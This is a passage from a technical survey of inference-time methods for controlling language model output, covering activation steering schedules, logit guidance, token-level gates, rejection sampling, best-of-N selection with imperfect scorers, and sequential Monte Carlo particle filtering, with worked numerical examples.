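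- Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the activation to a fixed target s, so h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂. The target lies a chosen number of standard deviations from the average projection of the positive examples.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects the activation across the threshold, so h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂. With α = 1 the activation ends up as far above m as it was below.

With m = 0, s = 4 and α = 1, the two rules add these amounts along v̂:

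| Projection ρ | Target rule adds | Mirror rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, an activation just short of the threshold gets a large push under the target rule but hardly any under the mirror rule.

The experiments steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B against system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive. On the Llama model, fixed steering and both new rules recovered similar amounts of the wanted behaviour, with honesty scores of about 62 to 77 and compassion scores of about 71 to 78. Coherence stayed between about 87 and 95 at the best layers. But fixed steering lowered scores on all three general benchmarks at its chosen settings, and it produced the most repetition in conversations of five or ten turns. Its coherence also declined in the ten-turn conversations, while coherence under the two new rules held steady.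 The mirror rule preserved general ability best and produced the least repetition.

The target rule had one clear failure, which came when steering Llama towards honesty. Activations from neutral prompts lay near or below the threshold, so the rule steered text that had no honesty problem and lowered benchmark scores.

### Guidance strength at the logits

Some methods steer the logits instead of the activations. They add a guidance score g(w) to the logit of each candidate token w, multiplied by a strength γ:

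z′(w) = z(w) + γ · g(w), which gives p′(w) ∝ p0(w) · exp(γ · g(w))

The methods differ in where g comes from. GeDi uses a language model trained to generate text of a given class, and DExperts subtracts the logits of an "anti-expert" model from those of an "expert". *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAI, which needs no extra model. It counts tokens to find which are typical of texts with the wanted quality, such as a particular reading level. At each step, it adds a constant δ to the logits of the most typical tokens among the model's most likely candidates. Limiting the boost to these candidates helps prevent words that don't fit.

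The strength δ directly changes token probabilities. If one token has a probability of 10% and only it gets the bonus, δ = 0.75 raises it to 19%, δ = 1.5 to 33% and δ = 3 to 69%. When An and colleagues varied δ on Llama 3.1 8B, reading-level accuracy peaked at 1.5 and then fell, much like the inverted U of activation steering. At its main settings, SWAI matched the requested reading level in 84.5% of texts, compared with 37.1% for prompting, and had a lower perplexity (8.9 against 12.0). For politeness, it was also more accurate than prompting (77.2% against 56.7%) but had a higher perplexity (25.9 against 18.6).

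SWAI keeps δ constant, but the formula also allows it to vary. Replacing γ with γ_t = γ₀ · exp(−t/τ) makes the guidance fade over time. In the example, the bonus would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 after about 0.7τ tokens, lowering the token's probability from 33% to 19%. A sampler can also choose γ afresh at each step, for example as the largest value that keeps p′ within a set KL divergence of p0. Once it has z and g, it can try another γ by recomputing only the softmax, whereas trying another activation strength requires rerunning the model's later layers. Setting γ to zero at some tokens makes the schedule a gate that restricts steering to the remaining tokens.

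### Gates, from whole prompts to single tokens

The coarsest gate decides once, from the prompt, whether to steer at all. Conditional activation steering, for instance, can push the model towards refusal only when the prompt meets a condition such as asking for something harmful. Unrelated prompts then get the base model's ordinary output. Once the gate opens, though, the answer can suffer all the damage of fixed steering. A finer gate decides at each token:

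h′_t = h_t + m_t · α · v, where m_t is 1 or 0

The share of tokens with m_t = 1 is the gate's budget. Testing whether it matters which tokens a gate selects requires a baseline that selects them at random. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) provides one by steering each token with probability p, regardless of the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction of full steering, but reaching 75% of the full effect on fear and sadness took up to 70% of the tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the probability that a classifier assigned to fear rose by 0.251 when the gate steered 90% of tokens and by only 0.108 when it steered half, so the effect fell proportionally more than the number of steered tokens.

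The team also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens of a response, with one coin flip deciding whether to steer that response at all. At similar shares of steered tokens, this did about as well as scattered steering on fear and worse on toxicity. The averages obscure the fact that some responses got no steering.

Steering strength and frequency partly substitute for each other. As the share of steered tokens fell, the best strength rose, because fewer tokens had to produce the steering effect. All these experiments used three guards against incoherence. The first rescales each steered activation to its original length, the second limits its projection onto v, and the third lowers the logits of tokens that the text has already used. In one test on Gemma, switching the guards on cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. They add almost no overhead, so they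 are worth trying with fixed steering before adopting a more complicated method.

A gate can instead target tokens where the model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution. As Eshraghi and colleagues describe it, Sparse Inference-time Alignment adjusts the logits only at these tokens, using a separately trained model's estimates of the reward that each candidate token will lead to. Its developers report a better balance of alignment and efficiency from steering 20% to 80% of tokens than from steering all of them. Steering can easily change the text where the model is uncertain, but the behaviour isn't necessarily missing there.

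### Steering the tokens that lag behind

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) proposes two gates that test directly for the missing behaviour. Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) uses only the current token, while Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a memory of recent tokens. Both build the steering direction from the ten sparse-autoencoder features that differ most between texts with and without the behaviour.

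CFP measures how far the activation already extends along the wanted direction. If this alignment is below a threshold, it steers the token. The team sets the threshold on separate prompts so that the gate uses its budget, for instance half of all tokens. CLABS goes through five steps at each token:

1. Standardise the alignment by subtracting its average over the calibration texts and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the result a_t, so that a_t = 0 is typical.
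2. Compute the error e_t = a* − a_t, where a* is the level of alignment that the gate tries to hold.
3. Update a leaky average of the errors, ē_t = (1 − β) · ē_t₋₁ + β · e_t, which starts at zero and gradually forgets old errors.
4. Set the steering probability to b + κ_P · e_t + κ_I · ē_t, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.
5. Steer the token with that probability.

The experiments used a* = 0.75, β = 0.2, κ_P = 1.0 and κ_I = 0.2, so the average covers roughly the last five tokens. The constant b is set so that the gate meets its budget. The example below uses three tokens with invented alignments and b = −0.4.

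| Token | Alignment a_t | Error e_t | Leaky average ē_t | Steering probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 0.50 = 0.100 | −0.4 + 0.50 + 0.2 · 0.100 = 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.00 | 0.8 · 0.100 + 0.2 · 1.00 = 0.280 | −0.4 + 1.00 + 0.2 · 0.280 = 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.8 · 0.280 + 0.2 · 0.50 = 0.324 | −0.4 + 0.50 + 0.2 · 0.324 = 0.16 |

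Tokens 1 and 3 have the same alignment, but token 3 is more likely to be steered because the text has lagged since token 1. CFP with a threshold of 0 would steer only token 2. The memory makes only a modest difference at these settings. An error that persists eventually counts as 1.2 times its size, while one that flips sign at every token counts as about 1.02 times its size.

A gate that responds to its own effects might overshoot and oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that it settles if alignment responds linearly to steering and the gains are small enough. With their settings, this means that steering one token must not shift the next token's alignment by more than the fraction of alignment that normally carries over. The proof covers only the linear approximation, not real text. Both gates add about a millionth of the computation needed to run the model and require no extra pass.

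To measure side effects, the team applied the toxicity-reducing direction to Gemma 2 2B while it answered 200 ordinary instructions. GPT-5-mini compared each answer with the unsteered model's.

| Method | Tokens steered | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0% | 23.0 | 0.91 | – |
| Full steering | 100% | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% |
| Random gate | 50% | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% |
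| Entropy gate | 50% | 28.1 | 0.84 | 54.0% |
| CFP | 50% | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57.1% |
| CLABS | 50% | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% |

With half the tokens steered, CLABS brought perplexity almost back to the unsteered level. The random gate steered the same number of tokens and did much worse, so the choice of tokens matters as well as their number.

A separate test measured how much of the steering effect CLABS retains. Models continued neutral sentences while being steered towards fear or sadness, and CLABS kept 89–92% of the shift that full steering produced while steering about half the tokens. This does not show that CLABS keeps about 90% of the effect at a perplexity of 23.9, because the two tests used different targets, prompts and sampling settings. When the instruction answers were steered towards fear, CLABS kept the text fluent, with a perplexity of 25.4 compared with 48.6 for full steering,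 but made the answers less useful. The judge preferred the CLABS answer to the unsteered one only 44.6% of the time.

One smaller experiment measured behaviour and fluency together, on toxic prompts with half the tokens steered. Steering at a constant rate reduced the toxicity score by 0.12, at a perplexity of 9.8. Reacting to the current token alone reduced it by 0.21 at a perplexity of 8.9, and the full CLABS rule reduced it by 0.24 at 8.6. Unsteered text had a perplexity of 8.4. Most of the improvement over constant steering came from reading the current token. The memory added only 0.03 to the toxicity reduction, and each score had a standard deviation of 0.02. This small gain is a reason to start with the simpler CFP unless the budget is tight.

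The comparison with full steering is less fair than the comparison among gates. Every method used the same α, and the results don't include full steering at a lower strength. Strength and frequency partly substitute for each other, so full steering with a lower α might recover some of the lost fluency. Both models were small and had no instruction tuning, so the figures may not carry over to large chat models.

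### Mistakes that a better schedule cannot repair

These methods, like ordinary generation, never revise a sampled token, so after a mistake a gate can only change later tokens. In the toy model of weddings and engines, if the text opens with "The engine", a gate that tracks the wedding topic measures low alignment and steers more strongly, which makes "The engine married" more likely. Going back and choosing another opening would be better, and some methods combine a gate with regeneration.

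Even a low error rate per token adds up over a long text. If full steering causes a serious error at 1% of tokens and a good gate reduces this to 0.2%, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens falls from 87% to 33%. That is a large improvement, but a third of the answers still contain an error that the method cannot remove.

A poor steering direction is harder to detect because the gate usually uses the same direction to determine when to steer. In one of Eshraghi and colleagues' examples for fear, both CFP and CLABS continued the prompt "Let's be friends!!" with remarks about the word "fear". If the direction partly represents the word instead of the emotion, mentioning the word raises the measured alignment and the gate reduces steering, even though the text doesn't express much fear. Better timing also cannot supply information that the vector lacks, such as the facts that Bas and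 Novak's model needed to imitate public figures. Detecting either failure requires a score computed on the text itself, independently of the steering vector.

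## Rejection sampling and best-of-N selection

Rejection sampling scores finished texts from the base model, so there is no steering vector to damage the prose. For a yes/no potential φ, the procedure is:

1. Generate a complete text s from the base model p0.
2. Compute φ(s).
3. If φ(s) = 1, return s. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

If the potential is graded and its highest possible value is M, step 3 accepts s with probability φ(s)/M.

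The accepted texts follow the target distribution σ exactly. With a yes/no potential, the chance that a draw produces s and passes is p0(s) · φ(s). Summing these products over all texts gives Z, the chance that a draw passes. Among passing draws, s therefore appears with probability p0(s) · φ(s)/Z, which is σ(s) by definition. In the toy model, 10,000 draws yield about 198 accepted copies of "The couple married" and 2 of "The engine married", so 99% of the accepted texts are sensible.

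The cost depends on Z. The chance of at least one success in n draws is 1 − (1 − Z)ⁿ, which gives these figures for a behaviour with a base rate of 2%:

| Draws | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 149 | 95% |
| 228 | 99% |

Requests need 50 draws on average, but more than a third need more, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number has no guaranteed upper limit. Capping the number of draws limits the computation, but some requests then get no answer. For any one prompt, the texts returned under a cap still follow σ. The distance of σ from the base model is log(1/Z), so each extra nat multiplies the average number of draws by about 2.7.

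A base rate averaged over prompts can understate how many draws the method needs. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the measured success rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If half of all prompts lead to a wedding 3.9% of the time and the other half 0.1%, the average is still 2%, but the mean number of draws needed is about 513.

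### Learning from rejected drafts

Plain rejection sampling discards failed drafts without using them to improve later ones. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARS, which reduces this waste for constraints that a program can check on unfinished text, such as the grammar of a programming language. CARS keeps a tree of openings that cannot lead to a valid text. As it generates each draft, it records every next token that would break the constraint, including those the model did not choose. It then subtracts the probability of these invalid openings from that of every shorter opening that leads to them.

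In the toy model, CARS has recorded every invalid second word after one draft starting with "The couple" and one starting with "The engine". The remaining probability is 0.0396 after "The couple" and 0.0004 after "The engine", so from then on CARS chooses "The couple" 99% of the time and every draft passes. CARS remains exact because it removes only texts that would have failed.

Parys and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 100 distinct molecules of a given chemical class. Plain rejection needed 793 drafts on average, and CARS needed 183. On an XML task, CARS took 440 drafts to produce 100 valid files, while plain rejection did not get there within 2,000. CARS can still fail when valid text is very rare. When the Qwen models wrote test files for a database, no exact method, including CARS, produced 100 valid files within the limit.

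CARS helps little with most behaviours that people steer towards. A text that has not yet mentioned a wedding may still do so, and a curt opening may lead to a warm reply. If no opening can be ruled out, the tree records only complete failed drafts, and CARS uses about as much compute as plain rejection sampling.

### Rejecting single tokens

Rejection can also work one token at a time. Masking has to check every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, which is slow if the constraint is an arbitrary program. Adaptive rejection sampling draws one token and checks only that one. If the token is invalid, the sampler removes it from the candidates and draws again. Lipkin and colleagues found that two or three checks per token were typically enough. On a pattern-matching task, adaptive rejection sampling took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for masking.

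The method is faster than masking, but it samples tokens with the same probabilities, so it distorts the probabilities of whole texts in the same way. Drawing more samples does not reduce this distortion. In one example from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, the KL divergence between grammar-masked samples and the target stayed the same however many samples the model generated.

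The distortion arises because each step rescales the valid tokens' probabilities to sum to one. Let Z_t be the base model's total probability for the valid tokens at step t. Rescaling divides the chosen token's probability by Z_t, so a finished text's probability is its base-model probability divided by Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T. Weighting each text by this product cancels the division. In the toy model, masking produces "The couple married" and "The engine married" equally often, but their weights are 0.0396 and 0.0004. Given enough samples, choosing between texts in proportion to these weights restores the 99-to-1 odds of σ.

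Computing Z_t exactly would mean checking the whole vocabulary again. Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling (AWRS), which Lipkin and colleagues introduced in April 2025, estimates it from a few extra draws:

1. Draw tokens, removing each invalid one, until a token x passes. Let n₀ be the number of rejected tokens and ψ₀ their total probability under the base model.
2. Continue with the remaining tokens until another draw passes, and let n₁ be the number of new rejections. This draw may produce x again.
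3. Estimate Z_t as (1 − ψ₀)/(n₀ + n₁ + 1).
4. Append x to the text and multiply the text's weight by the estimate.

Suppose that a single invalid token has a probability of 0.6, so the true Z_t is 0.4.

| Order of draws | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, valid | 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Valid, invalid, valid | 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Invalid, valid, valid | 0.6 | (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2 |

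Individual estimates are rough, but their average is 0.16 · 1 + 0.24 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.4, the correct value. An estimate that is right on average is enough to weight the partial texts in a particle filter.

Lipkin and colleagues tested AWRS inside a particle filter with five particles, using 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. They compared it with unweighted token-level rejection and with whole-text rejection from ten drafts. Each cell gives the score, from 0 to 1, and the seconds per example.

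| Task | Base model | Token rejection | Whole-text rejection | AWRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (SQL) | 0.530 (0.79 s) | 0.569 (1.07 s) | 0.600 (2.76 s) | 0.608 (5.33 s) |
| JSON documents | 0.683 (2.37 s) | 0.781 (3.78 s) | 0.845 (6.24 s) | 0.903 (10.51 s) |
| Inferring an agent's goal | 0.032 (1.07 s) | 0.180 (0.77 s) | 0.205 (4.55 s) | 0.528 (2.62 s) |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.150 (0.52 s) | 0.568 (0.58 s) | 0.539 (1.96 s) | 0.568 (1.52 s) |
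| Pattern matching | 0.570 (0.10 s) | 0.993 (0.13 s) | 0.781 (0.28 s) | 0.990 (0.36 s) |

The weights mattered most for goal inference, where the base model rarely succeeded. They made no real difference for molecules and patterns, where the check permits a token only if some valid ending exists, so token-level rejection never reaches a dead end. For database queries, AWRS was barely more accurate than whole-text rejection and took almost twice as long. Parys and colleagues also found little difference in accuracy on the same query benchmark (57.8% for CARS and 56.7% for AWRS), but CARS averaged 1.11 drafts per query while AWRS used ten particles.

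### Best-of-N

All of these token-level methods need a check that works on unfinished text. Best-of-N needs only a score for finished text and, unlike rejection sampling, always returns something. With a yes/no score and N = 16, if 2% of drafts show the behaviour, it returns a text with the behaviour 28% of the time and a failed draft otherwise.

Many papers state that best-of-N lies exactly log N − (N − 1)/N nats from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. The gap can be large for a yes/no score, as the example with a 2% base rate shows when ties are broken at random:

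| N | Texts with the behaviour | Upper bound (nats) | Actual KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 64% | 2.93 | 1.84 |
| 150 | 95% | 4.02 | 3.53 |
| 1,000 | ~100% | 5.91 | 3.91 |

The actual divergence levels off at log 50, the distance of σ, because extra drafts change nothing once one has passed. With a fine-grained score and a model that rarely writes the same text twice, the bound is nearly exact and the divergence keeps growing with N. In that case, best-of-N has no fixed target distribution and moves steadily towards the highest-scoring texts as N increases.

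The number of drafts limits how much incoherence this selection can introduce. A text must be among the N drafts to be selected, so best-of-N can make it at most N times as likely as under the base model. If the base model garbles one text in 1,000, best-of-16 returns garbled text at most 1.6% of the time, even if the scorer gives it higher scores.

### When the classifier is wrong

Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of the base model's texts. A classifier accepts 90% of the texts that show it (its recall) and 1% of those that do not (its false-positive rate). Of 100,000 drafts:

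- 100 show the behaviour, and the classifier accepts 90 of them.
- 99,900 do not, and the classifier accepts 999 of them.

Only 90 of the 1,089 accepted texts, or about 8%, show the behaviour. Rejection sampling has worked correctly here, but it samples from the base model conditioned on the classifier's verdict, not on the behaviour. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal this problem, because about one draft in 92 passes, which looks much better than the one in 1,000 that would pass a perfect classifier.

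Iyengar derives a formula for a sampler that draws N texts and returns a random accepted one. Write p for the base rate, τ for the recall and f for the false-positive rate. The chance that a draft shows the behaviour and passes is a = τp, and the chance that it passes at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). The sampler then returns a text with the behaviour with probability

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one draft passes, which approaches one as N grows. The ratio a/s does not depend on N, so drawing more samples cannot raise the success rate above it. In the example, 100 drafts give a success rate of 5.5%, and the ceiling is 8.3%. Raising the ceiling to 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of labelled data, since a classifier that makes no errors on 10,000 negative examples could still plausibly have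 a rate of 0.03%.

Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose that 2% of off-target texts are misleading, and that each judge wrongly accepts these 60% of the time but never accepts other off-target texts. One judge's false-positive rate is then 1.2%, but a large panel accepts nearly all the misleading texts, which raises the rate to 2%. If each judge recognises any genuine example 90% of the time, the panel raises recall only from 90% to 100%. If 2% of all texts show the behaviour, the share of accepted texts that show it falls from about 60% to 51%. Iyengar shows that extra votes lower this share whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on the science benchmark GPQA.

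Programming tasks provide direct evidence of the ceiling. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) resampled programs until one passed a benchmark's basic tests, then checked it with a much larger test suite. Weaker models produced more false positives, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the team penalized false positives, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. Prompts that need many attempts tend to be harder, and a passing draft on a hard prompt is more likely to be wrong, so passing after many attempts is weaker evidence that a draft is correct than passing early.

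### Over-optimising the score

With a graded score, the problem can get worse as N grows. If one draft in 200 is nonsense that the scorer rates above every good text, best-of-10 returns nonsense 5% of the time, best-of-100 39% and best-of-500 92%. The average score keeps rising as nonsense becomes more common, an effect called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the true quality of best-of-N output either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. If quality rises and then falls, one value of N is best. The paper's HedgeTune algorithm finds that value from a sample of texts rated by both the scorer used for selection and a more trusted judge. This one-time calibration is a sensible precaution for any best-of-N system, because the selection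 scores alone do not show where true quality starts to fall.

Another remedy, soft best-of-N, draws one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the score and a larger λ makes the probabilities more even. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of responses. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-N achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached roughly 50.

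*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses weights that grow only linearly with the score, and proves that quality does not decline as N increases. It also proves a limit on every method that draws and scores base-model texts. In the worst case, the loss in true quality is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²), where ε is the scorer's typical error on base-model texts and C measures how rare good texts are. When the goal is σ for a yes/no condition, C equals 1/Z, where Z is the base rate. The bound is then about 1.8ε at a base rate of 2% and 7.9ε at 0.1%, so the same scorer is less dependable for rarer behaviours.

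Cautious weights also give up some of the benefit when the scorer is reliable. Best-of-Tails, which Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, proposed in March 2026, adjusts the caution for each prompt:

1. Draw N texts and scale their scores to between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate from the top scores, about √N of them, how densely the candidates crowd towards the maximum. Call this estimate κ.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate over many prompts.
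4. Draw one candidate with probability proportional to [1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the weights become those of soft best-of-N. At α = 2, they are linear. With λ = 0.2, three candidates would have these chances:

| Score | Best-of-N | α near 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 59% | 45% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 36% | 38% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 5% | 17% | 22% |

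If high scores are rare, α stays low and the method favours the top candidates. If many candidates score close to the maximum, small differences between them are more likely to come from scorer error, and α rises. Hsu and colleagues tested up to 1,024 candidates on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Accuracy under best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while the linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true quality than the linear rule and avoided best-of-N's later decline. Its estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 candidates, so the method is unsuitable for many applications.

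It is also possible to improve the score itself. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, published in May 2026, add up the scores of several models, including the base model's own log-probability for the text. They fit the weight of each score on 200 labelled questions. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, they drew up to 200 candidates from one small model and scored them with four. Picking the candidate with the highest combined score gave these accuracies:

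| Model that writes the candidates | Single draw | Best-of-N with the best uncalibrated score | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration added one to three points except with the strongest model, so most of the improvement came from best-of-N itself. In a test on science questions with an artificial scorer, calibration also protected against an inaccurate scorer. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, the fitted weight became negative, so a higher score counted against an answer.

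Including the base model's log-probability penalises text that is unlikely under that model, but a large weight on this term could harm coherence by favouring loops. Repetitive text can have a very high probability, as the perplexity example showed. Wang and colleagues tested only question answering and maths, where a correct answer is little evidence of good prose. For open-ended text, the ratings that set the weights should therefore include coherence.

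## Particle filtering step by step

Best-of-N uses as much computation on a draft that goes wrong in its first sentence as on a good one. Particle filtering, or sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), avoids this waste by scoring unfinished drafts and replacing weak ones with copies of strong ones, which then continue in different ways.

Suppose a reply has five sentences, all of which must be polite, and each sentence from the base model is polite half the time. Then Z is 1/32, or about 3%, and best-of-8 finds a fully polite reply 22% of the time. A filter with eight drafts checks after every sentence and replaces each impolite draft with a copy of a polite one. It fails only if all eight drafts turn impolite at the same sentence, which has a 1/256 chance of happening at each sentence. It succeeds 98% of the time and generates no more tokens than best-of-8. This advantage disappears if nobody can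 judge the behaviour until the last sentence, because the filter cannot replace bad drafts before then.

### The procedure

The partial texts are the particles, and K is their number. The filter needs a proposal q that writes the tokens and a potential φ that can score unfinished text as well as finished text. In outline, the version that Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe runs as follows:

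1. Start K copies of the empty text, each with weight 1.
2. Extend every unfinished text by sampling from q, either by one token or up to a checkpoint such as the end of a sentence.
3. Multiply each text's weight by the factor given below.
4. Compute the effective sample size, ESS = (Σw)² / Σw². If it is at or above the threshold, skip step 5.
5. Resample. Fill K places by drawing from the current texts with probability proportional to their weights, allowing repeats. Give every place the average of the old weights.
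6. Return to step 2 until every text has ended. Then draw one text with probability proportional to its weight.

The factor in step 3 is

[p0(new tokens | text so far) / q(new tokens | text so far)] · [φ(longer text) / φ(shorter text)]

The first ratio corrects for any difference between the proposal and the base model, and equals 1 when the proposal is the base model. The second ratio replaces the text's old score with its new one. The intermediate scores cancel over a whole text, so only the finished text's score remains in the target. Early scores affect which texts survive resampling, but the output distribution still approaches σ as K grows.

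A text that ends early keeps its place and its weight while the others continue. Lew and colleagues point out that if the empty text has a score of 1, the average weight at the end of a run is also an unbiased estimate of Z. A user can therefore estimate from the same runs how rare the behaviour is for a given prompt.

Loula and colleagues require that a partial text score zero only if all its continuations also score zero. A yes/no check for the word "wedding" breaks this rule because it gives most openings zero, even though the word could still appear later. If every text scores zero, the filter has nothing to copy and must start again. Behaviours that can appear late therefore need a graded estimate of how the text will turn out, which a twist function provides.

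*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) uses this loop to control sentence structure, and *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it to speed up generation.

### An example with four texts

Suppose K = 4, the ESS threshold is 2, and φ estimates the chance that a text will mention a wedding. The base model writes the tokens, so each text's weight equals its current score until the first resampling.

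| Text | Weight at first check | Weight at second check | Share at second check | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75.5% | 3.02 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.4% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.4% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 5.7% | 0.23 |
| ESS | 2.5 | 1.7 | | |

At the first check the weights add up to 1.6 and their squares to 1.02, so the ESS is 1.6²/1.02 = 2.5 and the filter continues without resampling. Text 4 then changes the subject, and its score falls from 0.6 to 0.06. The ESS is now 1.06²/0.6636 = 1.7, which is below the threshold, so the filter resamples. Text 1 gets about three of the four places. A typical outcome is three copies of text 1 and one of text 2, each with a weight of 1.06/4 = 0.265.

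Before this step, three of the four texts had at most a 10% chance of success, whereas now three are copies of text 1, which has an 80% chance. The texts are also less varied, because only two of the four openings remain. Any flaw in the opening of text 1 now appears in all three copies, and text 4 is gone even if its next sentence would have returned to the wedding.

The ESS does not reflect this loss. It jumps to 4, its maximum, because all the weights are equal again. It measures only how evenly the weight is spread, so three identical texts with equal weights contribute as much to it as three different ones.

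At the next update, suppose the three copies of text 1 go from a score of 0.8 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, while text 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The copies then have weights of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.13, and text 2 has a weight of 0.265 · 0.8/0.1 = 2.12. If the texts ended here, the final draw would return text 2 about 75% of the time, although one copy of text 1 scores higher. Text 2 had only a 33% chance of surviving the four independent draws, and dividing by its old score gives it a large weight to make up for the runs in which it was lost. This correction is right on average over many runs, but it makes any single run noisy.

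### Choosing the settings

Computation and memory use grow with K, the number of particles. Ten particles generate about ten times as many tokens as one text, but a graphics processor can extend all of them in one batch, so the waiting time grows by less. Each particle also needs memory for the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens. Lew and colleagues save computation with a tree-shaped cache, in which texts with the same opening share stored results. *Power-SMC* (2026), a filter for reasoning problems, processes the prompt once and copies the result to every particle. How many particles a task needs depends on how far the proposal is from the target.

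Checking after every token lets the filter react quickly, but it can make the comparison unfair. After ten tokens, one text may have completed a sentence while another is halfway through a clause, and a classifier may score the second one lower for that reason alone. Loula and colleagues therefore let each Python program finish its current line before comparing it with the others. *Power-SMC* checks every 64 tokens. For behaviours such as politeness, the end of a sentence is a natural checkpoint. Checking there also reduces the amount of scoring. With ten particles and replies of five sentences and 100 tokens each, a judge scores 50 texts instead of 1,000, though best-of-10 would need only ten scores.

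The ESS threshold sets how uneven the weights may become. At a threshold of zero, the filter never resamples, and the method reduces to importance sampling, which generates K texts independently and uses the weights only for the final draw. At a threshold of K, it resamples whenever the weights differ at all. *Power-SMC* uses K/2, while Loula and colleagues mention K/3 as an example and used 0.9K in one comparison. In the example with four texts, a threshold of K/3 would have postponed the resampling at the second check, while 0.9K would have triggered it at the first, when text 4 still looked promising. According to *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, resampling makes the texts less varied but more representative of the target, so filters usually resample only when necessary.

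The last choice is how to draw the copies. Multinomial resampling makes K independent draws. In the example, text 1 then takes all four places 32% of the time, three places 42% of the time, and two or fewer 25% of the time. Systematic resampling removes most of this luck:

1. Lay the texts end to end on a line of length 1, giving each a stretch as long as its share of the weight.
2. Pick a random starting point between 0 and 1/K.
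3. Take the text at that point and at every further step of 1/K.

Text 1 covers the line from 0 to 0.755. With four points spaced 0.25 apart, three always land in that range, and the fourth does so only 2% of the time. The expected number of copies is the same under both schemes, so there is little reason not to use the systematic one. The choice may not matter much in practice, though. In *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* (ICML 2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues found that their results on reasoning problems depended only slightly on the scheme.

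### From demonstrations to benchmarks

Lew and colleagues proposed SMC steering in 2023 and released LLaMPPL, a library in which a user writes the condition as a short program. When words were limited to five letters or fewer, their filter continued the prompt "The Fed says" with whole sentences about the Fed buying debt, where masking had run into dead ends such as "mortg".

They also compared the method with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step. With a large beam, the completion was the single word "no". Its probability is about 8 in a million, which is still higher than that of any one long sentence, because the model spreads its probability over so many of them. Beam search looks for the single most probable text, so a more thorough search can give a worse answer. A particle filter instead samples texts in proportion to their probability, and more particles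 bring it closer to σ.

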